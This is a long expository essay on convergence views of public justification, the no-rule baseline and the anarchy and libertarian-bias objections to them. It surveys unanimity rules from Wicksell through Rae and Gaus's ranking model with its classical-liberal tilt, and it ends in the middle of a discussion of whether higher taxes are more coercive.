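# The anarchy and libertarian-bias objections to convergence views of public justification

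## What convergence views require, and where a baseline comes in

Many liberal philosophers hold that rules must be publicly justified, meaning that a rule has legitimate authority only if it is acceptable to each person it binds, after some correction of their beliefs and reasoning. These philosophers, called public reason liberals, disagree about which reasons can make a rule acceptable. Most hold a consensus view, on which only reasons that everyone shares, or can at least assess by common standards, count for or against a rule. A smaller group, led by the American philosopher Gerald Gaus, holds a convergence view, on which each person may accept or reject a rule for reasons that others do not share. Critics argue that a convergence view allows so many objections that it can justify no laws, or only those of a minimal state. Both criticisms depend on the baseline, which is the situation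 that holds if no proposal is acceptable to everyone, and with which people compare each proposal. Convergence theorists usually take the baseline to be the absence of any common rule, and much of the dispute is about whether they are entitled to do so.

The usual argument for public justification, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, starts from the claim that people are free and equal. They are free in that nobody is naturally subject to anyone else's moral or political authority, and equal in that everybody has this freedom. Those who make and enforce laws therefore owe some account of why the laws bind a person who disagrees with them. The argument also assumes that disagreement will last. John Rawls, whose *Political Liberalism* (1993) gave the idea its modern form, wrote of the "burdens of judgment": evidence is complex and conflicting, concepts are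 vague, and people weigh values in the light of different lives. Competent people can therefore reason carefully under good conditions and still disagree about religion and morality.

Without that premise, an official could simply tell objectors that the law is right and they are mistaken. With it, the official has a weaker case, because some objectors have reasoned as well as anyone. Actual consent would settle the matter, but hardly any law has everyone's consent. Public justification is meant to be a standard between truth and consent. The law must be justifiable to objectors from their own point of view, whether or not they have agreed to it. Charles Larmore appeals to respect, arguing that coercing people on grounds they could not reasonably accept treats them merely as means. Joseph Raz, a critic, doubted that there is any stable position between actual agreement and sound argument.

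### The principle and its parts

The many versions of the idea fit one formula, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* calls the Public Justification Principle. A coercive law *L* passes the test for a public *P* if and only if each member *i* of *P* has their own sufficient reason, *R*ᵢ, to endorse it. Schultz-Bergin (2021), in *Does Convergence Liberalism Risk Anarchy?*, a defence of the convergence view, states only the "only if" half. The objections need only this half, because it implies that *L* fails the test if even one member lacks sufficient reason to endorse it.

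The question of scope is what *L* can stand for. Rawls confined the requirement to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, such as voting rules, basic liberties and the distribution of income. Others apply it to ordinary laws or to all state coercion, and Gaus also applied it to social morality, the demands people make on one another without police enforcement. Theorists must also decide whether to assess rules individually or in groups. Gaus would judge laws separately when they don't strongly affect how each other work, as with a smoking ban and a corn subsidy. This choice can decide the outcome, because a person may reject a subsidy on its own but accept a whole budget that contains it. The public *P* is normally the citizenry of one state, and most theorists exclude future generations.

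A member has *sufficient* reason to endorse a law when some consideration favours it and nothing defeats that consideration. She need not think the law is the best available, have heard the reason from anyone, or have voted for the law.

### One law, different reasons

Suppose a law closes shops on Sundays. Anna, who has no religion, supports it because shop workers would otherwise rarely share a free day with their families. Daniel, a Christian, finds that argument weak, since employers could give staff other days off, but he believes that God commands rest on Sunday. On a convergence view, each has sufficient reason to accept the law, so it is justified to both. On a consensus view, Daniel's religious reason doesn't count towards justifying the law. The law must be justified by Anna's argument or one like it, which appeals to values that Daniel also recognises, though he gives them less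 weight here.

Consensus views vary in strictness. Jürgen Habermas wanted agreement to rest on identical reasons that convince everyone in the same way. Rawls seems to have asked for less, allowing citizens to cite different reasons for a law if each reason is one the others can accept as valid. Lister (2011), in *Does Public Reason Undermine Social Justice?*, attributes to Jonathan Quong and Micah Schwartzman a version that applies the unanimity test only to reasons, not directly to the law. The state may then act on plausible shared reasons even if people disagree about the balance of those reasons.

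Convergence theorists also exclude some motives. Kevin Vallier, who has defended the convergence view in a book, requires a reason to be *intelligible*, meaning that other people can see it as justified for Daniel by his own standards. Anna can accept that a biblical commandment meets this requirement without believing in it. Consensus theorists require more. An *accessible* reason must be justified for Daniel by standards that everybody shares, and a *shareable* reason must be justified for everybody by those standards.

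Convergence theorists defend the looser test by arguing that a theory which begins from the fact that free people reach different convictions should not ask them to set those convictions aside when they judge the laws that bind them. Quong objects that Anna cannot sincerely think Daniel is justified in accepting the law on a ground she believes false, unless she also holds that justification is relative to persons, which is a contested philosophical thesis. The thesis looks harmless in everyday dealings, such as trading apples for bananas, where each person has their own reason and neither needs to share the other's. But unlike a trade, which binds only the people who make it, the Sunday law binds every shopkeeper in the country.

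### Idealisation and the power to defeat

Neither camp counts objections exactly as people voice them, because people can withhold assent out of obstinacy, selfishness or confusion. Lister (2010) remarks in *Liberal Foundations of Democratic Authority* that a theory that gave force to every refusal would let "the largest, most sadistic brute" veto leaving the state of nature. Theorists therefore idealise by asking what reasons people would have with better information and better reasoning. Radical idealisation assumes complete information and flawless logic, but a real person may have no reason to care what so remote a counterpart would accept.

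Convergence theorists idealise moderately. Gaus credits each person with the beliefs they would be justified in holding after a "respectable amount" of good reasoning from their actual commitments. Vallier only corrects gross errors and ensures adequate information. Members of the idealised public also regard one another as free and equal, as Schultz-Bergin points out, so they raise no objection that depends on denying others that status.

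It is unclear how far this separates the two camps. In *Consensus, Convergence, Restraint, and Religion*, a review of Vallier's 2014 book on religion in politics, Billingham suggests that most consensus theorists also correct people's information and reasoning only moderately. But many of them idealise people's values more heavily. Rawls's reasonable citizens, for example, already accept an ideal of society as fair cooperation between free and equal persons. If Billingham is right, much of the diversity in a convergence theory comes from leaving people's values alone, and giving people better information would do little to reduce it.

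Ruth, a Seventh-day Adventist, is also subject to the Sunday law. She keeps Saturday as the sabbath and believes that state-enforced Sunday rest defies God's law. Her objection does not rest on gross error or deny anyone's equality, so moderate idealisation leaves it in place. On a consensus view, she would have to recast it as a complaint about religious liberty or unequal burdens, which legislators could weigh against the benefit to workers. On a convergence view, her conviction can be a defeater without being recast, meaning a reason that leaves her without sufficient reason to accept the law. The law then lacks public justification, however good Anna's and Daniel's reasons are.

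Gaus and Vallier set out this use of religious reasons in a 2009 paper, *The Roles of Religious Conviction in a Publicly Justified Polity*. Daniel's faith helps to justify the law only to Daniel, but Ruth's can defeat it for everyone, so one person may be able to block a proposal but can never adopt one alone. Christopher Eberle thought the resulting standard for coercion extremely demanding, and Vallier himself has written of its "troubling dark side".

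No one person can enact a law, and this protects people from neighbours who want to run their lives. Schultz-Bergin imagines Emily, who wants all her friends to eat vegan food when they dine together. Her proposal would coerce them, so she must justify it to them, and they owe her no justification for eating what they like. But the Public Justification Principle alone does not yield this result. It sets out what a law needs in order to pass but doesn't cover the absence of a law, which Emily may dislike as strongly as the others dislike her rule. To explain why the burden falls on her, theorists add a presumption in favour of liberty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Liberty Principle and under which, as the philosopher Stanley Benn put it, "the burden of justification falls on the interferer".

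### Acceptable compared with what?

Schultz-Bergin thinks that people can tell whether a rule is good only by comparing it with an alternative. He gives the example of three friends choosing a restaurant. Aly is a vegan, Barry wants steak, and Chris mostly wants company. If each friend accepted only their favourite, no restaurant would do. If each asks instead whether a restaurant is better than going home separately, several may pass, including an Indian restaurant with plenty of vegan and meat dishes. A restaurant that specialises in exotic meats still fails, because Aly would rather miss the dinner. The baseline here is going home separately, and it determines what each friend gives up by rejecting a restaurant.

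Laws raise the same ambiguity. Lister shows this with two rival laws, A and B, and 0, which is having no law on the subject. Someone may reasonably reject A because B is better. If that were enough to defeat A, and preferring A were enough to defeat B, people would end up with 0 even where they all agree that 0 is worse than either law. Gaus avoids this by comparing each proposal only with 0. The eligible set consists of the proposals that everyone ranks above 0.

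The choice of baseline matters so much because the rule is unanimity. A majority vote on the Sunday law would produce a winner without giving either option a privileged position. Under unanimity the law fails, since Ruth ranks it below free opening hours. Free opening hours would also fail if they needed everyone's acceptance, since Anna ranks them below the law. One of the two must still prevail, so an idealised unanimity requirement, in Lister's phrase, "needs a default". Ruth gets her way if the baseline is no law, and Anna gets hers if it is the Sunday law, even though their rankings are the same in both cases.

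Convergence theorists usually choose the no-rule baseline, on which there is no common policy on the matter and each person acts on their own judgment. Schultz-Bergin, following Gaus, derives it from the premise that motivates public justification, which is that nobody is naturally under another's authority. If so, only departures from that condition need justifying.

### Three charges

The anarchy objection is that no law passes the test. David Enoch, its best-known advocate, argues that everything remains controversial among moderately idealised people. "Anarchy" here means that no law has legitimate authority, not that disorder would follow. A defender of convergence can answer the strict form of the objection by finding one law that everyone ranks above the baseline. Basic rights of person and property are plausible candidates, since almost any plan of life goes better when other people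 respect them.

Someone who accepts that reply can still raise the libertarian-bias objection. Everyone may prefer a basic system of rights to none, while the people most hostile to the state rank laws against discrimination, or public welfare, below having no law on those subjects. Their preferences would then set the limits of government for everyone, which Schultz-Bergin calls the "min-archy" version of the complaint. This objection is awkward for liberals who use public justification to stop the state from promoting a contested ideal of the good life. Reasonable people also disagree about distributive justice, so the same argument seems to rule out redistribution. Lister (2010) examines this problem in *Public justification and the limits of state action*. How much the argument rules out depends on where idealised people would rank particular laws, and on whether they judge a welfare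 law alone or as part of a whole system of property.

A further charge is that the no-rule baseline is itself a partisan choice. This could be true even if the anarchy and libertarian-bias objections both failed, because a starting point can favour one side however many laws turn out to be justified. The baseline places the burden of justification on people who want help or protection from others, but not on people who want to be left alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly describes a presumption against exercising political power as controversial because it seems to exempt refusals to aid others from any need for public justification. The same question arises for the rules of an AI system, since the people they affect disagree about what the system should do. If those people agree on no rule for a contested request, the system will still answer, refuse or stay silent, and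 it is not obvious which of these counts as having no rule.

Natural freedom gives the no-rule baseline some support, but it shows at most that commands need a justification, not that leaving a matter without a rule treats everyone fairly. Lister expects reasonable people to disagree about the right default. This is a problem for anyone who holds, as the democratic theorist David Estlund does, that every doctrine used in political justification must be acceptable to all qualified points of view, because the baseline must then be acceptable to them too. A theorist who exempts the baseline must explain why this one disputed premise may settle the outcome for people who reject it.

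## Unanimity and the status quo before convergence liberalism, 1896 to 1999

Economists and political scientists argued about unanimity, and what should happen when agreement fails, for most of a century before Gaus and Vallier faced the same question in giving each citizen the power to defeat a law. The earlier writers mostly discussed real votes, in which people can bargain and bluff, rather than the reasons of idealised citizens.

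### Consent to taxes

In an 1896 essay, "A New Principle of Just Taxation", the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed that parliaments should approve public spending only by near-unanimity. He wanted to stop majorities from voting themselves benefits and making other people pay for them. Parliament would vote on each spending proposal together with the taxes to fund it. If a harbour, for example, is worth more to the country than it costs, some division of the cost leaves every group better off, and a proposal with that division should win almost everyone's support. If no division would leave every group better off, the harbour is probably not worth building. Wicksell did not require full unanimity because a single holdout could then block a good proposal, or demand something in return for agreeing to it.

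The default in this scheme is no spending. In *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975), a critique of unanimity rules, the American political scientist Douglas Rae reads the proposal as requiring agreement for a programme to continue as well as to start, so existing programmes lapse when agreement ends. Rae adds that the scheme applies only to questions that involve spending. Wicksell also accepted that a just tax presupposes a just distribution of property and income. This is a large concession, because people who start with more can hold out for better terms.

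### Buchanan and Tullock's two costs

In *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock extended the argument from taxes to collective decisions in general. They imagine a person choosing voting rules for the future without knowing which side of later disputes he will be on. He expects two kinds of cost. External costs are the losses that other people's decisions impose on him without his consent, such as a tax for a service he doesn't want. These fall as the number of people who must agree increases, and reach zero under unanimity, since he can then veto anything that would harm him. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise with that number.

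A rational person picks the rule with the lowest total. For some activities this may be majority rule, which Buchanan and Tullock regard as only "one among many practical expedients". Everyone might even agree to a constitution that lets majorities decide. But they argue that if bargaining took no time or effort, no one would have a reason to accept less than unanimity.

External costs may not disappear under unanimity, because a veto can leave a harm in place. Buchanan and Tullock appeal to compensation to answer this. Suppose a factory's smoke dirties the surrounding houses. If the smoke costs the residents more than a filter would cost the firm, some set of payments makes both sides better off with the filter, and a proposal that includes those payments can pass unanimously. They conclude that if no such payments exist, the externality is "only apparent and not real".

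In their version of the deal, the state taxes the residents and subsidises the firm for installing the filter. The residents pay because the smoke is already there and the firm can veto any proposal that leaves it worse off. If the parties had started from clean air, with the residents holding the veto, the firm would have had to pay them for permission to pollute. Both deals are unanimous, but the money moves in opposite directions. Poor residents may also be unable to offer enough, in which case their loss does not count as real under the test. In another chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock observe that the initial definition of property rights limits the harm people can do to one another privately. The unanimity rule then protects whatever that initial definition allows, whether or not everyone agreed to it.

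### What a veto does to each side

Buchanan and Tullock gave no exact comparison of voting rules. Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, supplied one by counting how often a person can expect to lose. A voter loses when a policy she favours fails or a policy she opposes passes. Rae treats both losses as equally bad and looks for the rule that minimizes their total frequency.

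Suppose three voters are each equally likely to want or oppose a change, whatever the others think. Under majority rule, a voter loses only if both others disagree with her, which happens a quarter of the time (½ × ½). She therefore gets her way 75% of the time, the figure Rae gives for a committee of three. If change instead requires unanimity, a voter who wants it succeeds only if both others want it too, which happens 25% of the time. A voter who opposes it always succeeds, because her own vote is enough to stop it. Since she is equally likely to be on either side, she gets her way 62.5% of the time overall. The last column of the table reverses the default, so that the change goes ahead unless all three vote to keep things as they are.

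| How often a voter gets her way | Majority rule | Unanimity needed to change | Unanimity needed to keep things as they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| If she wants the change | 75% | 25% | 100% |
| If she opposes the change | 75% | 100% | 25% |
| On average | 75% | 62.5% | 62.5% |

Reversing the default leaves the average chance of getting one's way unchanged but swaps the two sides' chances. The imbalance grows with the size of the group. With 101 voters, majority rule gives a voter on either side about a 54% chance, while requiring unanimity for change gives opponents a 100% chance and supporters almost none.

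Some of the model's assumptions are open to dispute. Voters hold their views independently and with equal intensity, and they can't buy one another's support, which Buchanan and Tullock would allow. The model also counts an unwanted change and an unwanted failure to change as equal losses, though Rae himself notes that a conservative might mind the first more. In the three-person case, majority rule produces each kind of loss one time in eight, while unanimity produces only failures to change, three times in eight. A voter should therefore prefer unanimity if she minds an unwanted change more than twice as much as an unwanted failure to change. Someone who thinks that interference needs a justification and non-interference doesn't may well weigh the losses this way, but that premise is the one in dispute, and the arithmetic doesn't support it.

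In his 1975 article, Rae used this imbalance to object to consent as a political ideal. Under a unanimity rule, he wrote, he could keep his twenty-seventh fur coat even if selling it would feed someone else's sick child. He also cited the political scientists Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom, who held that a government chooses a policy when it does nothing just as much as when it acts. If so, people who suffer from government inaction live under a policy they never consented to.

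Rae saw that a group that tried to remove the bias by requiring unanimity for every outcome, including the present one, could refuse both to change a policy and to keep it. Brian Barry had made a similar complaint in 1965, pointing out that the status quo often couldn't win the special majority that its opponents need. Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, later proved that the difficulty is general. For a choice between two options, no voting rule can give a minority a veto, treat both options alike, and avoid a tie whenever one option has more votes. A rule that keeps the veto must therefore leave some questions undecided or favour one option. Goodin and List note that the favoured option is usually the status quo but could be any option, and that the choice is arbitrary without a justification.

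### The status quo and the absence of rules

Rae's complaint about conservatism does not transfer directly to convergence views, because their default is no rule rather than the status quo. The two defaults coincide only where there is no law yet. When a country votes on its first income tax, a failed vote leaves incomes untaxed under either default. Once the tax exists, if the default is the status quo, its supporters can keep it by blocking repeal. If the default is no tax, its opponents can end it by withholding agreement.

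Rae finds the second kind of default in John C. Calhoun, the South Carolina politician and defender of slavery who opposed federal tariffs in 1828. Calhoun objected to tariffs already in force, so a veto over new laws would have been little use to him. On Rae's reading, he needed a doctrine that would protect his state from further damage and also let it escape existing policy. Under this default, which Rae calls "anarchic consensus", a policy lapses unless everyone continues to support it.

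The no-rule baseline of convergence views is closer to Calhoun's default than to a default that preserves existing law. It could be radical in a state with many laws, because old laws have to pass the same test as new ones. In the town with the Sunday closing law, Ruth's objection defeats the law whether the council is about to pass it or passed it a century ago. Under a status quo baseline, her objection would defeat the law only if the council had not yet passed it.

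Theorists can overlook this when they move from justification to institutions. Gaus argued that because coercion needs a special justification, legislatures should find it harder to pass laws than to reject them. Ganghof (2012), in *Does Public Reason Require Supermajoritarian Democracy?*, replies that a presumption against coercion is not a presumption against changing the law. Suppose the top tax rate is 80% and a bill would cut it to 20%. On Gaus's own view the higher rate is more coercive, yet a supermajority rule would help its defenders keep it. A consistent version of the proposal would need what Ganghof calls a "temporally neutral" veto, which would let a minority repeal old laws as well as block new ones. He doubts that such a veto would be stable, and does not propose it. But the tax example is a reason not to infer a bias towards existing law from a bias towards liberty.

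Prohibition is another possible default. A contributor to Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2015) thinks that Buchanan and Tullock at least implicitly begin from collective unanimity, where the group has authority over a whole area of life and acts within it are forbidden unless everyone allows them. Applied to Sunday trading, this would keep every shop closed until all the townspeople agreed to its opening. Each person would be fully protected from the others but could do very little without their permission. The convergence theorist's baseline lets each shopkeeper decide. Unanimity alone doesn't favour either arrangement, so a convergence theorist needs the presumption in favour of liberty to rule out general prohibition as the default.

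### Redistribution and the liberal dilemma

Liberal philosophers met the problem when they asked which uses of state power they could justify to everyone. Thomas Nagel's 1987 article "Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy" defended a requirement of this kind, but he was unsure whether egalitarian economic policy could meet it. According to Lister, Nagel thought it unreasonable to reject having a common military policy, but not unreasonable in the same way to reject redistributive taxation. The contrast depends on what happens if no policy passes. A pacifist and a general may disagree about the size of the army but both want the country to have a settled defence policy. A wealthy opponent of redistribution may be content with no redistribution, provided the state keeps enforcing property rights.

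Joseph Raz rejected the requirement of public justification. In "Facing Diversity: The Case of Epistemic Abstinence" (1990), he criticised Rawls and Nagel for trying to justify political principles without relying on their truth. He argued that recommending a theory of justice means recommending it as true or at least sound, so a philosopher cannot offer one as a guide to state action while setting aside whether it is true. If Raz is right, a redistributive tax can be legitimate because it is just, even if a reasonable person rejects it, and no default is needed that takes effect whenever someone objects. But rejecting the requirement also removes the assurance that public justification was meant to offer people who reason carefully and reach a different conclusion.

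Many liberals have a further reason to keep the requirement, because they also use it against perfectionist laws, which promote a contested ideal of the good life. A subsidy for opera might be perfectionist if its purpose is to lead people towards a more cultivated life. Simon Caney set out the dilemma in a 1999 essay, "Liberal Legitimacy, Reasonable Disagreement and Justice", which Lister quotes at length. Anti-perfectionist liberals say that principles of justice may rest only on considerations that nobody can reasonably reject. This test excludes contested ideals of the good life, but people also reasonably disagree about justice. Caney argued that, by the same test, the state should refrain from acting on principles of justice in much of "the economy, defence, and punishment". Liberals can relax the test and admit some perfectionist laws, or keep it strict and give up some laws that they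 believe justice requires.

They could escape the dilemma by showing that disagreement about justice differs from disagreement about the good life. Michael Sandel argued in 1998 that if modern societies contain reasonable pluralism about morality and religion, they contain it about justice too. His argument is hard to dismiss when informed people disagree about tax rates and the death penalty. But people can disagree about a particular law and still agree on the principle behind it, and Lister's later answer to the dilemma applies the unanimity test to the reasons for laws.

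Caney's list includes defence, which Nagel had treated as the easier case. The two views are compatible if Nagel was asking whether people could reject having any common defence policy, and Caney was asking whether they could reject a particular one. Some people will reasonably oppose an army of any given size and cost, even if nobody would prefer to have no defence policy.

Caney's conclusion that the state should abstain also assumes that abstention is the default. Two countries might have the same range of reasonable opinion about welfare, but only one has a generous welfare state. If unresolved disagreement preserves existing law, that country keeps its welfare state and the other cannot introduce one. If disagreement leaves no law in place, neither country may have a welfare state, but the same test then applies to the property laws that determine who holds wealth before any redistribution.

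## Gaus's ranking model and its classical tilt, 1996 to 2011

Gaus took the absence of a law as his default and argued for that choice. He also tried to show that some laws could survive even if any member of the public could defeat a law. In *Value and Justification* (1990), he had held that idealised people would accept liberal institutions and even agree on reasons for them. By *Justificatory Liberalism* (1996), he had concluded that public justification could not single out particular institutions, so he needed a way to choose among several acceptable ones. He applied the theory to taxes and property in *Coercion, Ownership, and the Redistributive State* (2010), and set it within a general account of social morality in his book *The Order of Public Reason* (2011).

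*Coercion, Ownership, and the Redistributive State* opens with the social contract. Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau tied the state's justification to consent, and Hume objected that they still had to explain why anyone must keep a promise. Gaus follows Kant and Rawls in treating agreement as a way of working out what people have reason to accept. The rankings of laws in his model therefore represent the reasons of members of the public rather than their votes.

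### The presumption in favour of liberty

The default rests on Gaus's presumption that people have no standing duty to justify their choices to others, but act wrongly if they interfere with another person's agency without justification. Suppose Ruth, the Seventh-day Adventist, opens her bakery on a Sunday. She does not have to justify this to her neighbours, but a neighbour who padlocks her door has to justify doing so to her.

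Gaus derives this from natural freedom and equality. If Ruth had to satisfy her neighbour before she could open, he would be entitled to decide what she does, and nobody naturally has that authority over an equal. She may therefore act on her own judgment. The neighbour who padlocks the door replaces her judgment with his and claims an authority he doesn't have. Only a reason that Ruth herself has can make his claim compatible with her equality. A law that fines Sunday traders interferes with her much as the padlock does, so its supporters must justify it, while nobody has to justify not having it.

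It is less clear what else counts as interference. If Ruth opens on Sundays, the baker across the street may have to open too or lose his customers. At night her locked door keeps out a homeless man who wants to sleep inside. The presumption doesn't settle whether she interferes with either of them.

In a note to the 2010 essay, Gaus grants that the presumption needs an argument of its own and refers readers to his 1990 book. In *Précis* (2013), a summary of *The Order of Public Reason*, he looks for support in ordinary moral practice, drawing on P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment". He argues that resentment makes sense only if the wrongdoer could have seen for herself a reason to act differently, so people who blame one another already treat each other as free and equal. This supports the view that demands must be justifiable to the people who face them. It gives less support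 to the asymmetry between acting and interfering, because people also resent those who let them come to harm.

Gaus and Shaun Nichols also ran experiments to show that other people share Gaus's intuitions about an example of the presumption of liberty. *How not to argue for the presumption of liberty* disputes what the experiments show and concludes that public reason liberalism is in serious jeopardy without the presumption.

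Gaus points out that customs can coordinate what people do even without a law, so most shops in a town without a Sunday closing law might close on Sundays anyway. He also holds that a law is justified only if people have an obligation to obey it, which is a higher standard than the state being permitted to enforce it. He doubts that the weaker standard is enough, because people might then be free to resist laws that the state was free to enforce, but he thinks his argument would work with either.

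### Four people and four laws

Lister reproduces Gaus's main example, in which four people consider four possible laws on one subject. The table lists each person's ranking of the laws from best to worst, with 0 standing for no law.

| Rank | Alf | Betty | Charlie | Doris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | B | A | A | A |
| 3 | C | D | B | B |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | D | 0 |
| 5 | D | C | 0 | C |

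A law belongs to the eligible set if it ranks above 0 in every column. C fails because Betty and Doris would rather have no law than C. D fails because Alf does not rank it above 0, although the other three do. A and B rank above 0 in all four columns, so the eligible set is {A, B}. Replacing 0 with a different default could change the set.

Gaus also removes any law that everyone ranks below some other law. If all four people ranked a fifth law, E, just below B and above 0, E would be eligible, but nobody would have a reason to choose it. This rule removes neither A nor B, since Betty prefers B to A and the others prefer A to B.

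People who dislike having no law have little power in this model. Charlie would accept any of the four laws rather than none, so he excludes nothing, and the eligible set would be the same without him. Alf excludes D only because he would rather have no law than D. A fifth person who preferred no law to all four would exclude them all. Adding people to the public can remove laws from the eligible set but can never add one.

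### Choosing one law from the set

All four people have reason to accept A and B, but they can't live under both. In *Justificatory Liberalism* Gaus relied on political procedures to choose between them. A majority vote would select A, and Betty would have reason to accept the result because A is better for her than no law.

People disagree about procedures too, so the same problem seems to return. Gaus answers that the procedure need only be reasonable, and Lister agrees. If everyone prefers each of several procedures to having none, it would be irrational to give them all up because none is everyone's favourite. Ganghof considers whether liberal principles too vague to determine a law could still determine one way of making laws. He argues that, on Gaus's premises, the only candidate is majority rule or another procedure neutral between the options.

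*The Order of Public Reason* adds a way of reaching one rule without justifying any procedure. Gaus models it as an impure coordination game, in which people all want to follow the same rule but disagree about which one. Suppose Betty would get 3 from following rule B and 2 from following rule A if everyone she deals with did the same, and proportionately less if only some did. When a share *p* of them follow A and the rest follow B, she gets 2*p* from following A and 3(1 − *p*) from following B. A becomes better for her once *p* passes 60%. For Alf, who has the opposite preference, A becomes better once *p* passes 40%. Each person who adopts A makes it more attractive to the rest, and in time A may become the established rule.

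Gaus holds that A is then the one publicly justified rule, even though the same people could have settled on B. A rule in force lets people form expectations and make demands that they could not base on a merely possible rule. But convergence can't justify a rule outside the eligible set, and Gaus accepts that societies get stuck with oppressive conventions. He calls political power useful but dangerous because the state can quickly move people away from such a convention, but can also move them to one that is not publicly justified.

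### What people need as agents

A single eccentric could defeat even a law against assault if she ranked it below having no such law. Gaus limits this possibility by fixing an order in which people settle questions. They first set aside their religions and ideals and consider what they need simply as agents, meaning people who have aims and act on their own reasons. Gaus argues that from this perspective everyone has reason to accept rights to freedom and to protection from harm, manipulation and invasion. They must then take these rights as given when they debate anything else.

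He then turns to what he calls jurisdictional rights, which give each person a sphere in which she decides by her own standards. Private property is an important example. Two farmers who disagree about how to use land don't need a common answer if each has his own field. Gaus believes these rights let people live together without resolving most of their disagreements.

The perspective of agency also supports some welfare provision. According to Bou-Habib's *Gaus on Coercion and Welfare-State Capitalism* (2016), Gaus thinks that people who reasoned correctly about what their basic capacity for agency requires would endorse minimal welfare rights. A rich person's dislike of taxes could not defeat a law that met those requirements.

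It is unclear how much this settles, because the rights are abstract. Gaus concedes that they are too vague to order social life until people agree on an interpretation, and each right has several. A right to property might cover only a home and personal belongings, or also factories and unlimited savings. So people who agree that there is a right to property can still disagree about almost everything that separates a low-tax state from a high-tax one.

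### The argument for the tilt

In the 2010 essay, Gaus argues that public justification is compatible with a large family of liberal views, from classical to egalitarian, but not with socialism. He also argues that within this family it tilts towards classical liberalism, which favours extensive private property and limited government.

The argument for the tilt begins from the premise that laws coerce people to different degrees. Gaus borrows Joel Feinberg's picture of a person's options as railway tracks, in which coercion closes some routes and makes others harder to take. He adds that coercion counts against a law, so a person deciding whether the law is better than none must weigh the coercion against the benefits. Reasonable people disagree about how much weight coercion should have, and Gaus calls those who give it more weight than others "Millians". A Millian may rank a highly coercive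 law below having no law even if she agrees with everyone else about what the law would achieve. Because unanimity is required, her ranking excludes the law.

Gaus notes that the argument needs only rankings, but numbers make it easier to follow. In this example, a public housing programme could be small, medium or large, with benefits of 10, 16 and 20, and 2, 5 and 8 units of coercion, respectively. Having no programme, with all other laws unchanged, has a value of 0. Everyone agrees on these figures, and people disagree only about how much weight each unit of coercion has. A programme's net value is its benefit minus that weight times its units of coercion.

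| Weight on each unit of coercion | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | −4 |
| 4 | 2 | −4 | −12 |

People with a weight of 1 like the large programme best. One person with a weight of 3 excludes it, and one with a weight of 4 also excludes the medium programme. Somebody who gives coercion no weight can't shift the set back towards larger programmes, because she ranks all three above 0 and so excludes none. The result depends only on whether the public contains any Millians, not on how common they are.

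The tilt is not automatic, since people can also reject a law for doing too little. Somebody might think that a small housing programme would help so few people that it is worse than none. That objection would rule out the small programme, and if the public also included the most committed Millian, no programme would be left.

Gaus relies on this possibility when he rejects a stronger version of the argument, which Lister quotes. Alf favours law A, and Betty favours law B, which involves more coercion. Alf reasons that if Betty accepts the greater amount of coercion, she must accept the smaller, so only A is justified to both. Gaus replies that Betty may believe the benefits begin only at the higher level of coercion, in which case she doesn't accept A.

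He also doesn't require each increase in coercion to be justified separately. In the housing example, moving from the small to the medium programme adds 6 units of benefit, but the person with a weight of 3 counts the extra coercion as 9 units against it, so she thinks the expansion is a mistake. She still prefers the medium programme to none, so on Gaus's test it stays in the eligible set if nobody has a higher weight. Voters could then choose it over the small one, because the tilt affects which laws are eligible but doesn't require people to choose the least coercive of them.

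### What the tilt permits and excludes

Gaus denies that his theory is libertarian. In his *Précis* he writes that libertarians move too quickly from a sound worry about state coercion to rejecting almost all state authority. He thinks that laws without authority could not define and protect people's basic rights, and that only some form of democracy can justifiably do so. In the 2010 essay he regrets that many readers think classical liberalism is represented by Robert Nozick's "night-watchman state", which does little beyond protecting people and property. He prefers Mill's account of the functions of government.

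Gaus does not claim that everyone must be a classical liberal. In Cato Unbound's *Peter Pan Strikes Back* (2011), Eric Mack calls this bad news for classical liberals, who can't show that theirs is the only reasonable position. On Mack's reading, Gaus offers their view a place in the eligible set alongside others.

The theory would still rule out much of what modern states do. Gaus (2010), in *On two critics of justificatory liberalism*, calls it a theory of "limited authority and limited government". Apart from defining and protecting rights, he would confine public policy to what he calls "practical Paretianism". A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, so this leaves little room for policies that help some people at others' expense. Gaus expects the objection that such a state would do far less than current ones. He answers that political philosophers should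 find out which uses of coercion people can justify, and need not assume that what existing governments do is justified.

Gaus's case against socialism relies partly on history. In a passage quoted in Mises Wire's *A Procapitalist Philosopher*, a sympathetic account of his work, he argues that every society with deep respect for personal freedom has had widespread private ownership of the means of production. He cites data from 2008 showing that countries with more economic freedom tend to protect civil rights better. This is stronger evidence against the socialist states that have existed than against arrangements that hardly any country has tried, such as the democratic market socialism that Rawls thought could be just.

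The tilt may also exclude Rawls's other favoured system, property-owning democracy, in which the state uses taxes and other measures to spread ownership of capital widely. Rawls contrasted this with welfare-state capitalism, which meets basic needs but allows large concentrations of wealth. Bou-Habib takes Gaus to order economic systems by increasing coercion: anarchy, laissez-faire capitalism, welfare-state capitalism and property-owning democracy. On this reading, everyone would accept the moves as far as welfare-state capitalism, but some would refuse to go further, so property-owning democracy is impermissible. This is a much stronger result than a tilt among acceptable liberal views.

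Bou-Habib's reading is hard to reconcile with the Alf and Betty case, where Gaus refuses to test each increase in coercion. Even a committed Millian might prefer property-owning democracy when comparing it directly with anarchy, which would make it eligible. To exclude it, Gaus would have to treat property as already settled and judge the additional taxes separately. Whether he may do so depends on how laws should be bundled.

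### Are higher taxes more coercive?

The tilt applies to redistribution only if higher taxes are more coercive. The writer Will Wilkinson doubted that they are, according to Mises Wire. He argued that a robber who mugs five people doesn't coerce them more if their wallets are full. Likewise, an 80% tax takes more money than a 20% tax but need not be more coercive.

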